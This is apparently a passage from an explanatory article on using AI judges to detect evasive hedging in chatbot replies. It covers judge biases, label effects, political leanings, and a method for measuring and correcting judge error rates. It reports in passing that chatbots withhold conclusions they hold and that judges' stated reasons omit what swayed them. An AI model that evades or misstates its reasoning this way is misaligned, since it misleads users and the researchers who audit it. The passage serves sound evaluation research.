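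Judges may also favour text from related models. *One Bias After Another* cites earlier research in which reward models ranked replies from their own model family slightly higher, and found that reward models favour or penalise the styles of particular language models. In the 2024 faithfulness study, Gemini Ultra was the judge and also scored highest. That doesn't show favouritism, because the judge was scoring wording and contradictions rather than quality, but it would be sensible to repeat the scoring with a judge from another company.

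Labels showing where a text came from can bias a judge's verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), judges tended to prefer whichever text was labelled "human" over the one labelled as a language model's. On one of the two datasets, swapping the labels shifted verdicts by 16 points for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini. The judges' explanations generally didn't mention the labels' influence. Researchers should therefore hide the source of each reply and shouldn't rely on a judge's explanation of why it called a reply evasive.

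Political replies are particularly hard to grade because the judge may have leanings of its own. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses OpenAI's test of political bias, in which a judge has to score every reply. The paper argues that the judge's own values settle unclear cases, although the score appears to follow from the instructions. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but its argument fits the finding in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that models took sides when judging questions they had answered neutrally.

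One way to test a judge for political bias is to give it pairs of replies that decline to assess a policy and differ only in whether the policy is associated with the left or the right. If the judge labels one version evasive more often, political bias is probably affecting its labels. The judge should also have a "can't tell" option, so that it doesn't have to give unclear cases a confident label.

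Another option is to add a measure that doesn't use a judge. *Relative Bias* (2025) compares replies by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Unlike a judge's labels, these comparisons give the same result every time. But embeddings also come from a trained model, as the paper acknowledges, and can carry its biases. The comparisons could show that a chatbot's political replies are unusual, but not that the chatbot had withheld a conclusion.

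### How to measure and correct a judge's errors

Researchers can test a judge much as they would test human raters, by adding hedges to answers of known confidence:

1. Ask the model each question many times. For contested questions, also push it equally hard towards each side. Keep questions on which its answer is always the same and questions on which its answers are evenly split.
2. Add the same hedges to answers from both groups. The hedges are unwarranted in the first group and warranted in the second.
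3. Have the judge label all the replies without telling it which group they came from.
4. Calculate the share of unwarranted hedges it catches and the share of warranted hedges it wrongly flags.

Like a human rater, an automated grader needs to see the model's repeated answers. Without them, it will flag calibrated and evasive hedges about equally often, unless it can guess from the topics. The test should also include vague replies and changes of subject, since a grader might catch unwarranted hedges but miss other forms of evasion.

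Suppose a judge catches 80% of evasive replies but wrongly flags 15% of the rest. The table shows its results on 1,000 replies, of which 200 are evasive.

| | Flagged as evasive | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not evasive | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The judge reports that 28% of the replies are evasive, although the true figure is 20%. Only 160 of its 280 flags, or 57%, are right. Researchers can correct the overall rate with a formula that epidemiologists use for screening tests:

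true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.28 − 0.15) ÷ (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.20. If the judge flags evasive and honest replies at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the correction can't be computed.

The correction's accuracy depends on how accurately the error rates were measured. If researchers measured the false-flag rate on 100 replies, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points. The ends of that range, 8% and 22%, would give corrected estimates of 28% and 10%. The correction also leaves the individual labels unchanged, so 43% of the flags would still be wrong. Training a model on those labels would often penalize it for honest uncertainty.

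Researchers should measure the judge's errors separately for each model they compare. Suppose two models are each evasive in 10% of their replies, and the judge catches 80% of the evasions from both. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first model's other replies and 15% of the second's, perhaps because it is biased toward the first model's style, the measured rates will be 12.5% and 21.5%, even though the models are equally evasive. The same can happen when comparing subjects, if a judge flags honest doubt about medicine but misses evasive lists of views about politics.

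Artificial hedges may also be easier to judge than those a model produces itself. Researchers should therefore have people check a random sample of the model's ordinary replies, with its repeated answers alongside. The sample has to include replies the judge didn't flag, because checking only the flagged ones in the example above would reveal the 120 false alarms but none of the 40 evasions the judge missed.
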